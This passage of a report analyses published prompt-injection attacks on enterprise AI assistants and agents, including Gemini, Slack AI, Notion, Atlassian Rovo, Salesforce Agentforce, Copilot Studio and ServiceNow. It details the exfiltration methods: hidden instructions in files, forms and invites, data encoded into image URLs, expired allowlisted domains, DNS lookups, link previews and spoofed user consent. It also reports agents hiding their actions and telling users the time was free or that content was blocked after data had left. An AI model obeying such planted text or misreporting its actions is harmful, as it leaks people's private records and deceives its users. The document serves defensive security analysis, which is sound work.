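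GeminiJack could expose more data than EchoLeak because its instructions could make Gemini run a further search across everything the employee could search. EchoLeak's instructions told Copilot to pick out sensitive information already in its context. The GeminiJack attacker did not need to know what the company was working on, because general terms such as "confidential", "acquisition" or "salary" were enough, according to TechRepublic's *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*.

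Google had resolved the flaw by November 2025. It changed how both products work with the systems that index and retrieve documents, and fully separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language-model workflows or retrieval as Gemini Enterprise. A document found through Vertex AI Search should therefore no longer be able to direct Gemini. But Gemini Enterprise still has to read retrieved documents to answer questions about them, so separating the products cannot fix the flaw on its own.

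Less is known about the rest of Google's fix for GeminiJack. Noma's report says the fix addresses "the core issue of instruction/content confusion". But Sasi Levi, who leads security research at Noma, said in SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* that Google had not disclosed the technical details. Levi did not know whether Google had cleaned the retrieved content, changed how it processed that content or restructured the retrieval. Noma could test from outside whether its own attack still worked, but a failed attack would not show that Google had removed the underlying confusion, which no vendor is known to have done.

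### A calendar event that held the stolen data

In January 2026, the application security company Miggo described an attack on Gemini that did not need an outside web server. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description field, which had no effect until the user asked Gemini something like "am I free on Saturday?" To answer, Gemini read the relevant events, including the attacker's. According to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), Gemini then summarised the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It told the user only that the time was free.

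The company's calendar settings determined whether the attacker could read the new event. Miggo wrote that the event was visible to the attacker in "many" enterprise configurations. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) uses the word "some", and SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* omits the condition. The condition is important for judging the risk because the attack is probably better suited to a colleague or business partner who can already see part of the victim's calendar than to a stranger.

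Blocking outside images and suspicious links would not have stopped this leak, because Gemini was using the calendar for its normal purpose. Nassi and colleagues had already shown that a planted title could make Gemini add events, but rated the privacy impact as negligible. That rating was reasonable for a fake appointment, but not if Gemini can copy private information into the event and the attacker can open it.

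The instructions also gave a filter little to detect, since a user could plausibly have asked for the same things. Google confirmed the flaw and added protections. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) reports that, according to Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, the attack got past the defences Google had introduced after the 2025 study. Those defences were supposed to make users approve risky operations on Workspace data. Either Google did not class creating an event as risky, or the check failed.

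### Phone notifications and a misplaced "yes"

After the 2025 study, one of its three researchers, Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, tested whether Google's repairs held. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published in June 2026, describes attacks that used a phone notification instead of a calendar invitation. The attacker had to send a message through Slack, WhatsApp, SMS or a similar app that would appear as a notification on the victim's Android phone. The victim then had to ask Gemini to read out the notifications, as someone might while driving.

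The simplest result, which involved no tools, was that Gemini announced messages nobody had sent. In one example, the user's manager supposedly asked for research documents to be put in a particular Drive folder. The attacker could impersonate someone the user trusted without knowing the manager's name, because Gemini could use the first real sender's name it found among the notifications. A listener who wasn't looking at the phone had no easy way to notice that the messages were fake.

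Getting Gemini to act was harder than it had been in 2025. Yair first tried instructions that waited for the user to say "thanks" or "yes", and Gemini refused every time. This is independent evidence that Google's repair had stopped the original technique. Through trial and error, Yair concluded that the software was probably checking whether the user's "yes" made sense as a reply to Gemini's last question.

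The new attack satisfied that check without the user's knowledge. Gemini asked for permission to open a window, but in a language the user did not understand or in on-screen text that it did not read aloud. It also asked a harmless question that the user heard. When the user said yes to that question, the software treated the answer as consent to open the window. In the same way, SafeBreach got Gemini to save a false fact in its long-term memory and to schedule a daily task that read the user's recent messages.

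SafeBreach also made a phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video. Google had begun checking web addresses before Gemini opened them, but Gemini followed redirects from an address that passed the check. EchoLeak had bypassed Microsoft's list of permitted domains in a similar way. SafeBreach simulated the redirect by setting the test phone to look for the company's own domain on a local server, and did not place a redirect on a public website.

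SafeBreach reported the attacks on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped them. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* says that Google made the change on its servers and that the researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

The episode casts some doubt on a forecast in the 2025 study. Nassi and colleagues estimated that five combined defences, including user confirmation, would make such attacks "unlikely". They thought an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors and perhaps several months to get past them. SafeBreach did not test the forecast directly, because Google had not adopted exactly that combination. Still, Yair reported using ordinary sentences to get around Google's version 52 days after Google's statement.

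## Which chat, document and ticket tools have been shown vulnerable?

Researchers made the assistants in Slack, Notion and Atlassian's products leak data in five attacks published between August 2024 and August 2026. A stranger usually can't post in a company's chat or edit its documents, but the planted instructions reached the assistants through a colleague's account, a file an employee uploaded, or a link. The vendors changed their software in response to four of the attacks. The other, against Atlassian's assistant Rovo, still worked on 5 August 2026, according to the firm that found it.

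### Slack AI and the channel with one member

Slack is a chat platform that sorts a company's conversations into channels. Only members can read a private channel, but everyone in the company's workspace can search and read a public channel without joining it. In 2024, an assistant called Slack AI used messages from both kinds of channel to answer employees' questions.

In August of that year, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how an attacker could use a public channel to steal a secret from a private one. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI features in other companies' products. In its demonstration, an employee kept an API key, a secret code that lets a program use an online service, in a private channel that nobody else could read. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, created a public channel, invited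 nobody, and posted a message that looked like an entry about the same key. The message contained instructions for the assistant to answer with an error notice and a link for logging in again, and to write the real key into the link's address.

When the employee asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the message containing the key and the attacker's message, and the model received them in one context. The model followed the instructions in the attacker's message and showed the employee a link that looked like a loading error. Clicking the link sent the key to the attacker's server.

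Slack's permissions worked as designed. The employee was allowed to read both the private message and, as a member of the workspace, the public one. But any member could also create a public channel and post in it. Because Slack AI searched all public channels, anyone with an account could add text that the assistant might use to answer a colleague's question.

Without the assistant, the employee would probably never have seen the attacker's message. PromptArmor notes that large companies have more public channels than their staff can track, and that a channel with one member appears only when somebody searches for it. Posting in public risks discovery, but SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reported that such a channel could easily go unnoticed.

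Slack could have blocked this version of the attack by limiting the assistant to channels the employee had joined. People often search because they don't know which channel holds the answer, so this limit would have made the product less useful. An attacker could also still have posted in a channel shared with the victim, although more people would have seen the message there.

Slack AI listed its sources below each answer, but in this case it cited only the employee's private channel. It omitted the attacker's message even though the message, unlike EchoLeak's email to Copilot, contained no instruction to hide it. The message didn't appear on the first page of ordinary search results either. In a second demonstration, an employee asked about messages from a particular person and received a link to a fraudulent (phishing) page. That time, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor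 concluded that the citations were partly random, so an employee could not rely on them to find out where an answer had come from.

### What Slack changed

Slack first replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which every member can search, and called this "intended behavior". Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. The search rule for public channels explains how the attacker's message reached the assistant, but it doesn't justify the assistant putting a private key into a link to an outside server.

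Slack deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published its findings. Slack (2024) said that, in very limited circumstances, someone with an account in the same workspace could have used the flaw to "phish users for certain data", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. It did not say what the patch changed. A spokesperson's statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* also described the danger as a phishing link, which may mean that Slack changed how the assistant handled links but not how it searched. SC Media did not get direct confirmation that the patch addressed PromptArmor's finding, but the matching dates make this very likely.

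Calling the attack "phishing" understates how hard it was to resist. Slack AI had already put the key in the link's address, so clicking the link was enough to leak it. In ordinary phishing, the victim must also type a password into a fake login page, so a careful person can still stop after clicking.

Slack's emphasis on existing accounts was fair for the attack PromptArmor tested, which required a dishonest employee or a stolen login. But on 14 August, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files and Google Drive documents. If an employee downloaded a PDF with hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack, the attacker would not need an account. PromptArmor thought this was very likely to work but had done its testing before the change. A year later, a researcher demonstrated an attack of this kind on Notion.

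### Notion's agent and its search tool

Notion is a platform where companies keep documents, notes and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that could draft documents, update databases and run on a schedule. Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity found an attack on these agents, which Willison discussed in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents* the day after the release.

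The attack used a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained white text on a white background. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes this text as resembling an internal work instruction. When the user uploaded the file and asked the agent to summarise it, the agent followed the hidden text. It took clients' names and revenue figures from a list in Notion, put them into a web address on the attacker's server, and entered that address into its web search tool.

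Notion's search tool could be used to steal data because it accepted web addresses as well as search terms, and an address sent the request to a server of the attacker's choice. A search query normally goes to a search engine, where the attacker can't read it. Willison suggested that Notion could prevent this for the time being by making the tool accept only search terms. The agent could also connect to services such as GitHub, Gmail and Jira, and Willison warned that any of these connections might provide another way to steal data.

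CodeIntegrity blamed the danger on a "lethal trifecta" of agents, tools and long-term memory, according to The Decoder. Willison's original version fits this attack better because it does not include memory, and the agent read the file and the client list in one session.

The test used Claude Sonnet 4, one of the leading models at the time, and showed that even a strong model could follow planted instructions. The published accounts give no figure for how often it did so. Notion now warns customers that smaller models "may be more vulnerable to prompt injection" and sensibly recommends larger ones for sensitive work.

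In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." A single attack on Notion can't establish such a broad claim, but the later attacks on Copilot and Gemini are consistent with it.

Notion announced several changes by 22 September. It improved its detection of planted instructions, including those in attached files, and required users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opened it. Administrators could also switch off agents' web access. The Decoder's list of changes does not include Willison's suggestion about the search tool. Notion acknowledges that "no system offers perfect protection against all attacks".

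### An approval that came after the leak

Less than four months later, PromptArmor's *Notion AI* described an attack in which Notion did ask the user for approval, but only after the data had leaked. In the scenario, a recruiter uploaded a candidate's CV and asked Notion AI to help update a hiring tracker, a Notion document with notes on job candidates. The candidate had put instructions in the CV in tiny white letters and covered them with a white picture.

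The instructions made Notion AI collect all the text in the hiring tracker, write it into a web address on the attacker's server, and insert an image with that address into the document. Notion then displayed a warning and asked whether the recruiter trusted the outside site, but it had already saved the edit, and the recruiter's browser had already requested the image. Whether the recruiter answered yes or no, the attacker's log contained salary expectations, comments on candidates and diversity hiring goals.

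Approval protects the user only if the software waits for an answer before it does anything irreversible. Saving an edit before asking the user is harmless in many cases, because the program can reverse it, for example by restoring a deleted paragraph. But it can't undo the request that loads an outside image. If the user rejected the edit, Notion could remove the image from the page but not the entry in the attacker's log.

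Asking the user before saving the edit would not have been enough if Notion had shown a preview of the edited page, because the preview would also have loaded the image. The program has to avoid loading the image until the user answers, for example by showing only its address as plain text. PromptArmor advised Notion not to load outside images automatically in pages that the assistant creates or edits. It also recommended a strong content security policy and warned against letting Notion's own image service forward requests to other sites, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

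Asking for the user's approval works only if the user understands the question. The address in Notion's warning contained text from the hiring tracker, so an attentive recruiter might have refused. In SafeBreach's attack on Gemini, the user said "yes" without knowing what it approved.

Notion also used a language model to scan uploaded files for malicious instructions. PromptArmor did not try to get past this scan because it was testing how data could leave Notion, so its demonstration doesn't show whether a real recruiter would have been warned about the CV. It argued that instructions in the file might cause the scanning model to classify the file as safe. An attacker could also put the instructions in a web page, a Notion page or a connected source, which Notion did not appear to scan.

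Notion told PromptArmor on 8 January 2026 that it had fixed the flaw involving document edits the night before. HackerOne, which first handled the report, had closed it as not applicable before Notion's own team knew about it.

PromptArmor had described a related but narrower weakness in Notion Mail, whose drafting assistant could put outside images into email drafts. The assistant appeared to read only Notion sources that the user named in the request, so the user would have to ask for a draft based on an untrusted page. The attack could then leak the request itself or the other pages named in it. PromptArmor reports a fix for document edits but does not mention one for Notion Mail.

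### A file that made Rovo open an address it had composed

Atlassian makes Jira, where teams track work as tickets, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Its assistant, Rovo, works across both and can also read other applications through connectors. Atlassian turns Rovo on by default for Standard, Premium and Enterprise customers.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes an attack that begins with a guide to organising a backlog, a team's list of outstanding tickets. An employee finds the guide online, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help with the team's Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as it should, but then follows instructions hidden in the guide. It adds the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's server and opens it. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and an employee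 who returns to the chat sees only the suggested ticket updates.

The attack also worked after PromptArmor had switched off web search for the whole organisation. Web search uses one tool to find pages and another to open them. According to PromptArmor, Atlassian's setting did not remove the tool that opens pages, so Rovo could still contact any server whose address it had. Rovo also did not check whether it had composed the address itself. Opening an address from a search result need not reveal anything private, but if the assistant builds the address from documents it has just read, the request can contain their text.

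An administrator could reasonably expect that turning off web search would also stop Rovo from contacting outside sites. The Hacker News found that Atlassian did not say on its page about the setting whether it covered web addresses the assistant composes. Copilot's code interpreter had a similar problem, but Microsoft had explicitly promised isolation.

PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, but The Hacker News objects that the employee has to give Rovo the malicious file and then make a request. The objection seems right, because an employee must find the attacker's file and choose to use it, whereas EchoLeak's email arrived without any help from its victim. PromptArmor says that support tickets, web pages and connected applications could also deliver the instructions, but its published demonstration uses an uploaded file. It also says that data could leak through the images Rovo displays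 from outside servers, though it did not demonstrate a complete attack using them.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked the firm and gave the report a case number, but PromptArmor says it heard nothing more and that Rovo was still vulnerable when it published its findings. The Hacker News found no update three days later and could not confirm a fix. Atlassian may have fixed Rovo since then. The evidence for this flaw is weaker than for the two in Notion, because Atlassian had not publicly confirmed it and The Hacker News knew of nobody who had independently reproduced the finding about the web-search setting.

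### RovoBlast: one link and a ready-made prompt

Two days after PromptArmor's article, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described a separate attack on Rovo that did not need a file. Rovo's chat page accepted a prompt as part of its web address, much as Copilot's search page did in SearchLeak. If a logged-in employee clicked a link containing the attacker's prompt, Rovo carried out the prompt with that employee's permissions, without showing a warning or asking for confirmation.

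A link to Rovo's chat normally includes the organisation's identifier, but Varonis found that if an attacker left it blank, Atlassian would send the employee to their default organisation. The same link could therefore work on employees of different companies.

*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, by a researcher using the name loacker, details the report sent to Atlassian through Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting security flaws. The prompt told Rovo to find private information and then help identify a picture whose address contained that information. This wording made the theft look like an ordinary request for help. When Rovo tried to fetch the picture, it sent the information to the attacker's server. A video with the report showed Rovo leaking an API key from a private Confluence page. The researcher also demonstrated the technique on data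 in Jira and in Microsoft's SharePoint and Outlook, which Rovo could read through connectors.

Varonis' own article focuses on another way to get data out, through a part of Rovo called ResearchAgent that can browse websites in several steps without further input. This agent could send internal company information to an outside site as part of its "research". Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, notes that this would have looked much like normal research in the logs.

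Varonis learned what ResearchAgent could do and what data Rovo could reach partly by asking Rovo. Its answer included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365 and databases. A language model can be wrong about its own abilities, so this list is weaker evidence than the recorded theft of the API key. Varonis also calls Rovo's defences against untrusted prompts "almost non-existent" and says one click was usually enough to make Rovo retrieve and summarise sensitive data, but it doesn't give a success rate.

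Atlassian fixed RovoBlast on its own servers on 8 July 2026, eight months after the first report. loacker, who reported the attack, tested the fix and found that the links no longer ran the attacker's prompt.

As publicly described, the July repair only keeps an attacker's prompt from getting into Rovo through a link, and an instruction planted in an uploaded file doesn't use one. The Hacker News points out that neither disclosure says whether the change affected the file attack. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks after the repair, which suggests the change did not. The published description also doesn't mention image fetching or ResearchAgent, though Atlassian may have restricted them without announcing it.

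### Where the five attacks differ

| Attack | How the instructions got in | What sent the data out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | Message in a public channel | The employee's browser, after a click on a link | Slack patched it on 20 August 2024 but gave no details |
| Notion, September 2025 | Uploaded PDF | The agent's web search tool | Notion announced stronger detection and link approval by 22 September 2025 |
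| Notion, January 2026 | Uploaded CV | The user's browser, when it loaded an image | Notion fixed document edits on 7 January 2026 |
| Rovo, uploaded file | Uploaded guide | Rovo's tool for opening web addresses | Open on 5 August 2026, according to PromptArmor |
| RovoBlast | Prompt inside a link | Rovo's image fetching or its ResearchAgent | Atlassian fixed it on 8 July 2026 |

In every case, the assistant put private data into a web address, and a request to that address then sent the data out. None of the attacks required the assistant to read anything its user could not. As The Hacker News says of the Rovo findings, the attacks created a new way for permitted data to leave without the employee choosing to send it.

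The attacks differ in how many people they could reach. The Slack attacker needed an account, which excluded most outsiders, but one message could affect any colleague who asked a related question. The malicious PDF, CV and guide did not require an account, but somebody had to give each file to the assistant. An attacker using RovoBlast needed neither an account nor a file and could send a link to thousands of people, but it worked only on those who clicked it while logged in.

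The routes by which data leaves also call for different defences. Varonis argues that an assistant can leak data even without direct internet access, and the two Notion attacks illustrate why. Switching off the agent's web access would have stopped the September attack, because the agent itself sent the data through its search tool. It would probably not have stopped the January attack, in which the agent only edited a page and the user's browser sent the data.

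## How can a stranger who only fills in a form reach company records?

Many companies have website forms where anyone can ask for a price, a demonstration or help with a product. The software saves the answers in an internal system, often a customer relationship management (CRM) database of customers and sales. If an AI agent later processes the enquiry, it reads a stranger's text while it has access to other people's records. Researchers have used such forms in three attacks on agents built with Salesforce's Agentforce and one on an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. A related attack on ServiceNow used one agent to recruit another.

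### From a web form to an agent's context

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature provides web forms for collecting leads, or possible customers. Outsiders such as conference attendees fill in these forms (SecurityWeek, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*), and their answers become records in the CRM. An employee may later ask an agent to summarise a new lead or draft a reply. The agent then fetches the record, which brings the stranger's text into its context. Companies can also set agents to start automatically when a record arrives, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for an employee to ask.

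Suppose Ruth's bicycle company invites shops to apply as dealers. An attacker can pose as a shop and put instructions in the comments box. The agent that checks applications may also be able to look up what existing dealers pay.

Companies can't easily block this route, because a sales form has to accept text from strangers to be useful. An attacker can also be fairly sure that someone will handle the submission, because employees are supposed to deal with every lead. Once the text is in the database, it may look much like a record that a salesperson typed in.

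### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain that had expired

Noma Security, which also found GeminiJack, reported the first of the Salesforce attacks on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

Noma first tested whether the agent would keep to its sales work by giving it unrelated requests, which it answered (Dataconomy, 2025). Noma then put a series of instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked about the lead, the agent carried out both the employee's request and the attacker's instructions, according to Salesforce Ben. It collected other leads' email addresses and wrote them into an image URL.

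Salesforce had a content security policy that should have stopped the browser from loading an image from an attacker's server. But Willison points out in *ForcedLeak* that the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Anyone can register a domain that its owner fails to renew, and Noma bought this one for about $5. Because the policy allowed the domain, the employee's browser requested the image, and the email addresses arrived in the log of Noma's server.

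EchoLeak needed a Microsoft service to pass the data on because the attacker did not control any domain on the allowlist. In ForcedLeak, the attacker could buy a domain that was on the list. A browser checks a domain's name but cannot detect a change of owner, so an allowlist's protection depends on how well its maintainer tracks who owns each domain.

Noma, which sells security for AI agents, gave ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4. The score reflects what an attacker might reach, but the published demonstration retrieved only the number of leads and their email addresses.

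Salesforce had repaired the flaw by 8 September 2025. It regained control of the expired domain, corrected the policy and began enforcing "Trusted URLs", a list of the web addresses to which its agents may send output. These changes dealt with how the data got out, but a stranger could still put instructions in a lead. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* quotes the company as saying that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area". Noma advised customers to search their existing leads for unusual submissions, which was sensible because a planted lead stays in the database after a repair.

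### PipeLeak: the same form, with email as the exit

In April 2026, Capsule Security described PipeLeak, an attack that also began with a lead form but sent the data out by email. A list of trusted web addresses does not help against this, since the agent never contacts the attacker's website.

A CSO article reposted on longform.social describes Capsule's demonstration. When an employee asked the agent to review a lead, the agent used a function to retrieve lead information and emailed the results to an outside address. The researchers made the agent retrieve and send many leads at once, so one form submission could expose much of the table.

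Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, reports that Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required a person to confirm emails by default. The quoted statement covers only that scenario, so it leaves open whether a slightly different form submission or a different tool would still have worked. Five months later, Zenity published an attack that used the same form and a tool that did not ask for confirmation.

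### SalesBleed: getting past the list of trusted addresses

Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and published it on 24 September. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM") (Antipov, 2026) describes SalesBleed as a chain of three problems.

One problem was in Trusted URLs, the safeguard that Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. It was meant to remove links and images that pointed to unapproved domains, but it mishandled some domain endings and sequences of special characters. Addresses containing these stayed in the agent's answer, so the agent could leak CRM data through the address of an image, as in ForcedLeak. Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the request had already been sent. Notion's warning to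 the recruiter had also come too late.

SalesBleed was zero-click only in a loose sense. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, writes that it worked without any interaction from the victim, but in Antipov's account an employee asks Agentforce to process the lead. The planted record stayed in the table, so every later request about that lead gave the attack another chance.

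In their demonstration, Zenity's researchers extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. They say they could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. A subagent is an agent that handles one kind of work for a larger one. Antipov says it can reach whatever the employee is allowed to open, whereas 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, says its reach depends on the permissions given to the agent itself. Customers would need to know which applies to estimate their exposure, because an agent with its own broad permissions could leak records that the employee had no right to see.

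### How a domain-name lookup can carry data

Poireault reports that the stolen data left through DNS, the domain name system, which translates names into the numeric addresses computers use to find one another. Before a browser can load anything from a website, it has to look up the site's address. It usually queries a resolver, a server that the employer or internet provider runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries the server that the domain's owner has chosen to handle lookups for that domain.

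A domain's owner can also put almost any words in front of its name. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore have an agent write a longer name that begins with a customer's name and the size of a deal. No computer with that name needs to exist, because the resolver has to query the attacker's server to check, and that server records the name, including the data in it.

This can work even when a company blocks web requests to unknown sites, because the lookup happens before the web request. The company's firewall may still let the resolver forward lookups, since employees couldn't use the internet without them. The data then leaves in the lookup, before the firewall refuses the connection to the attacker's site.

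A block does help if it prevents the DNS lookup. A filter can remove the attacker's address from the agent's answer, or the browser can reject the image before looking up its domain. The amount of data per lookup is also limited, because a full domain name can have only about 250 characters, with at most 63 between two dots. One lookup can carry a company name or a price, but an attacker has to split a longer text, such as a contract, across many lookups.

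Antipov and 三村 say the data got out in two ways, through an image in the employee's browser and through a link preview in Slack. They do not mention DNS, but the accounts are compatible, because a program has to look up a server's name before it can request an image or a preview from it. If the data was in the name, the lookup alone would have leaked it.

### SalesBleed in Slack

If Agentforce posted a link containing CRM data in Slack, Slack contacted the attacker's server to build a preview as soon as the link appeared. The request did not go through the employee's browser, so a content security policy on Salesforce's page could not stop it.

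The third problem was that an Agentforce action for replying to Slack threads could post without asking the employee for confirmation, and the message didn't clearly show who had caused it. An outsider could therefore use a lead form to post a phishing message in a company's internal chat under the agent's name. The 2024 attack on Slack AI, by contrast, required an account in the workspace. Employees may also trust the company's own agent more than an unfamiliar colleague, a danger that 三村 stresses.

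By then, Salesforce had responded to PipeLeak by requiring confirmation for emails by default. It had apparently not done the same for this Slack action, although both let an agent send text to other people. Zenity confirmed on 20 August that Slack messages showed who had started them, and on 21 September that they required approval by default. Poireault dates the Trusted URLs fix to 18 August, and the other two accounts say Zenity confirmed it on 19 August. 三村 notes that SalesBleed has no CVE and that public sources report no real attacks.

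### ShareLeak: a form in SharePoint

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own agents. Capsule reported a flaw in it to Microsoft on 24 November 2025 and later described the flaw, under the name ShareLeak, together with PipeLeak. The attacker filled in a form connected to SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared files and lists. According to a copy of the VentureBeat article on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, the text in the comment field imitated a system message, which developers use to give a model its instructions. The attack fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model may judge a passage's role more by its style than by its label.

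In Capsule's demonstration, the agent looked up customer data in connected SharePoint lists and emailed it to the attacker through Outlook. In *AgentFlayer*, Zenity Labs had already used an email to hijack a customer service agent built with the same tool.

MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, shows that Microsoft assigned the identifier, CVE-2026-21520. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) gives the severity score as 7.5 and Microsoft's rating as "Critical". The score assumes that the attacker needs no account and that no user has to act. That fits an agent that starts automatically when somebody submits a form, which would make ShareLeak closer to a true zero-click attack than EchoLeak or SalesBleed.

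An attacker may not need a form if a company lets the public talk to its agent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a test in which the security company built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio, then used direct prompt injection to make it reveal customers' card details and book a trip for $0.

### Did ShareLeak still work after the patch?

Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January 2026. Claw Times later wrote that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". If that is right, customers were still exposed three months after Microsoft declared the problem solved.

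The evidence does not support Claw Times's claim that the patch failed. The VentureBeat article says that one of Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing, but that the data got out anyway. It doesn't say that this test took place after the patch. The article reads more naturally as a description of the original attack, in which a warning failed to stop the agent from sending an email. Claw Times seems to have mistaken the failure of that safeguard for a failure of the patch.

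Accounts closer to the two companies also suggest that the patch stopped ShareLeak. According to the CSO article on Capsule's research, Microsoft carried out the mitigation internally and users need to take no further action. Microsoft's entry, as STAR Labs reproduces it, lists an "Official Fix" and no known exploitation. Neither proves that the fix would withstand a reworded attack, because "Official Fix" means only that the vendor has released one. VentureBeat's argument that patches alone can't eliminate this class of flaw is a reasonable warning about future attacks, but it isn't evidence that ShareLeak still worked after the patch.

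### ServiceNow: one agent recruits another

Companies use the ServiceNow platform to handle requests to departments such as IT and human resources. Its agents, part of a product called Now Assist, can work in teams. An agent that lacks the tools for a task can find another that has them and pass the task on.

In November 2025 AppOmni, a SaaS security company, showed that planted instructions could exploit this arrangement. A user with few permissions put instructions in a record, and a more senior colleague later had an agent process it. That agent might only sort requests, but the instructions made it call on a more powerful agent, which could read and change other records or email their contents out. The attack, which AppOmni called "second-order" prompt injection, worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on.

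The second agent was more powerful mainly because of its tools. By default, ServiceNow's agents act with the permissions of the person who started the task, so the attacker gained that person's permissions. The danger was greatest when an administrator started the first agent. A company that reviewed its agents one at a time could easily have missed this risk, since the agent that read the planted text looked harmless on its own.

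ServiceNow and AppOmni largely agreed on what happened but disagreed about who should prevent it. ServiceNow replied that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni blamed the default settings rather than a bug in the AI, because those settings put agents in the same team and let them discover one another.

ServiceNow was right that customers could change the configuration, for example by separating powerful agents from those that read untrusted text. But many customers probably never made this "configuration choice". They would have had to know that an agent for sorting requests could call on one that edits records, and then decide to allow it. A safer default would have kept agents apart until an administrator connected them.

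AppOmni's attacker was an insider with an account, unlike the strangers in the other attacks. But an outsider's text might reach the same agents if a company lets customers submit requests through a public page.

### What each attacker needed and could reach

| Attack | What the attacker needed | Data in reach | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | A public lead form and an expired domain | Leads and other CRM data; the demonstration took email addresses | Salesforce regained the domain, corrected its policy and enforced Trusted URLs |
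| PipeLeak | A public lead form | Lead records in bulk | Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made confirmation the default for emails |
| SalesBleed | A public lead form and a server to receive the data | Leads, accounts and whatever else the agent could query | Salesforce repaired Trusted URLs, labelled Slack messages and required approval for them |
| ShareLeak | A form connected to SharePoint | Customer data in connected SharePoint lists | Microsoft patched Copilot Studio on its own servers |
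| ServiceNow | An account that could write to a record | Records open to the person who started the agent | ServiceNow clarified its documentation |

Salesforce's published changes restrict where an agent can send data or require a person to approve sending it. None of them reduces how much the agent can read while it handles a stranger's text. Yet an agent that summarises one enquiry rarely needs the email addresses of every other lead. If it could open only the record for that enquiry, an attacker would have little to steal. Some tasks need wider access, such as checking whether the person is already a customer, but a search that returned only yes or no would often be enough for those.

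## What changes when outside agents are connected to these tools?

Connecting an agent to several products can create the lethal trifecta even when each product is fairly safe alone. Suppose a bicycle company keeps its designs on a file platform where no outsider can write. Its help desk accepts messages from anyone but stores little worth stealing. Its chat program previews links, which is harmless while only employees post them. An engineer then connects an AI agent to all three so that it can answer warranty questions. An attacker posing as a customer can now send a complaint that instructs the agent to find a design and post part of it in the chat, inside a link to the attacker's server. When the chat program requests the link to build a preview, it sends that text to the attacker.

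Each vendor could have tested its own product thoroughly without finding the problem. The security company Snyk (2025) uses the term "toxic flow analysis" for examining how untrusted input, an agent that can act, and sensitive data combine in such cases.

Many of these connections use MCP. An employee works in a client, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, which connects to MCP servers. Each server is a small program that gives the model tools for a particular product, such as searching tickets or posting messages. Anyone can write a server, including the product's vendor. The model reads the server's descriptions of its tools, so whoever writes them can also plant instructions there. Microsoft describes this attack on a finance team's agent built in Copilot Studio, and Atlassian warns that a server's maker can change the server after customers have judged it safe.

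### How a link preview leaks data

Slack, Teams and Telegram can all preview posted links. If a link points to an attacker's server, the preview sends that server the same kind of request as a click would, but before anyone has read the message.

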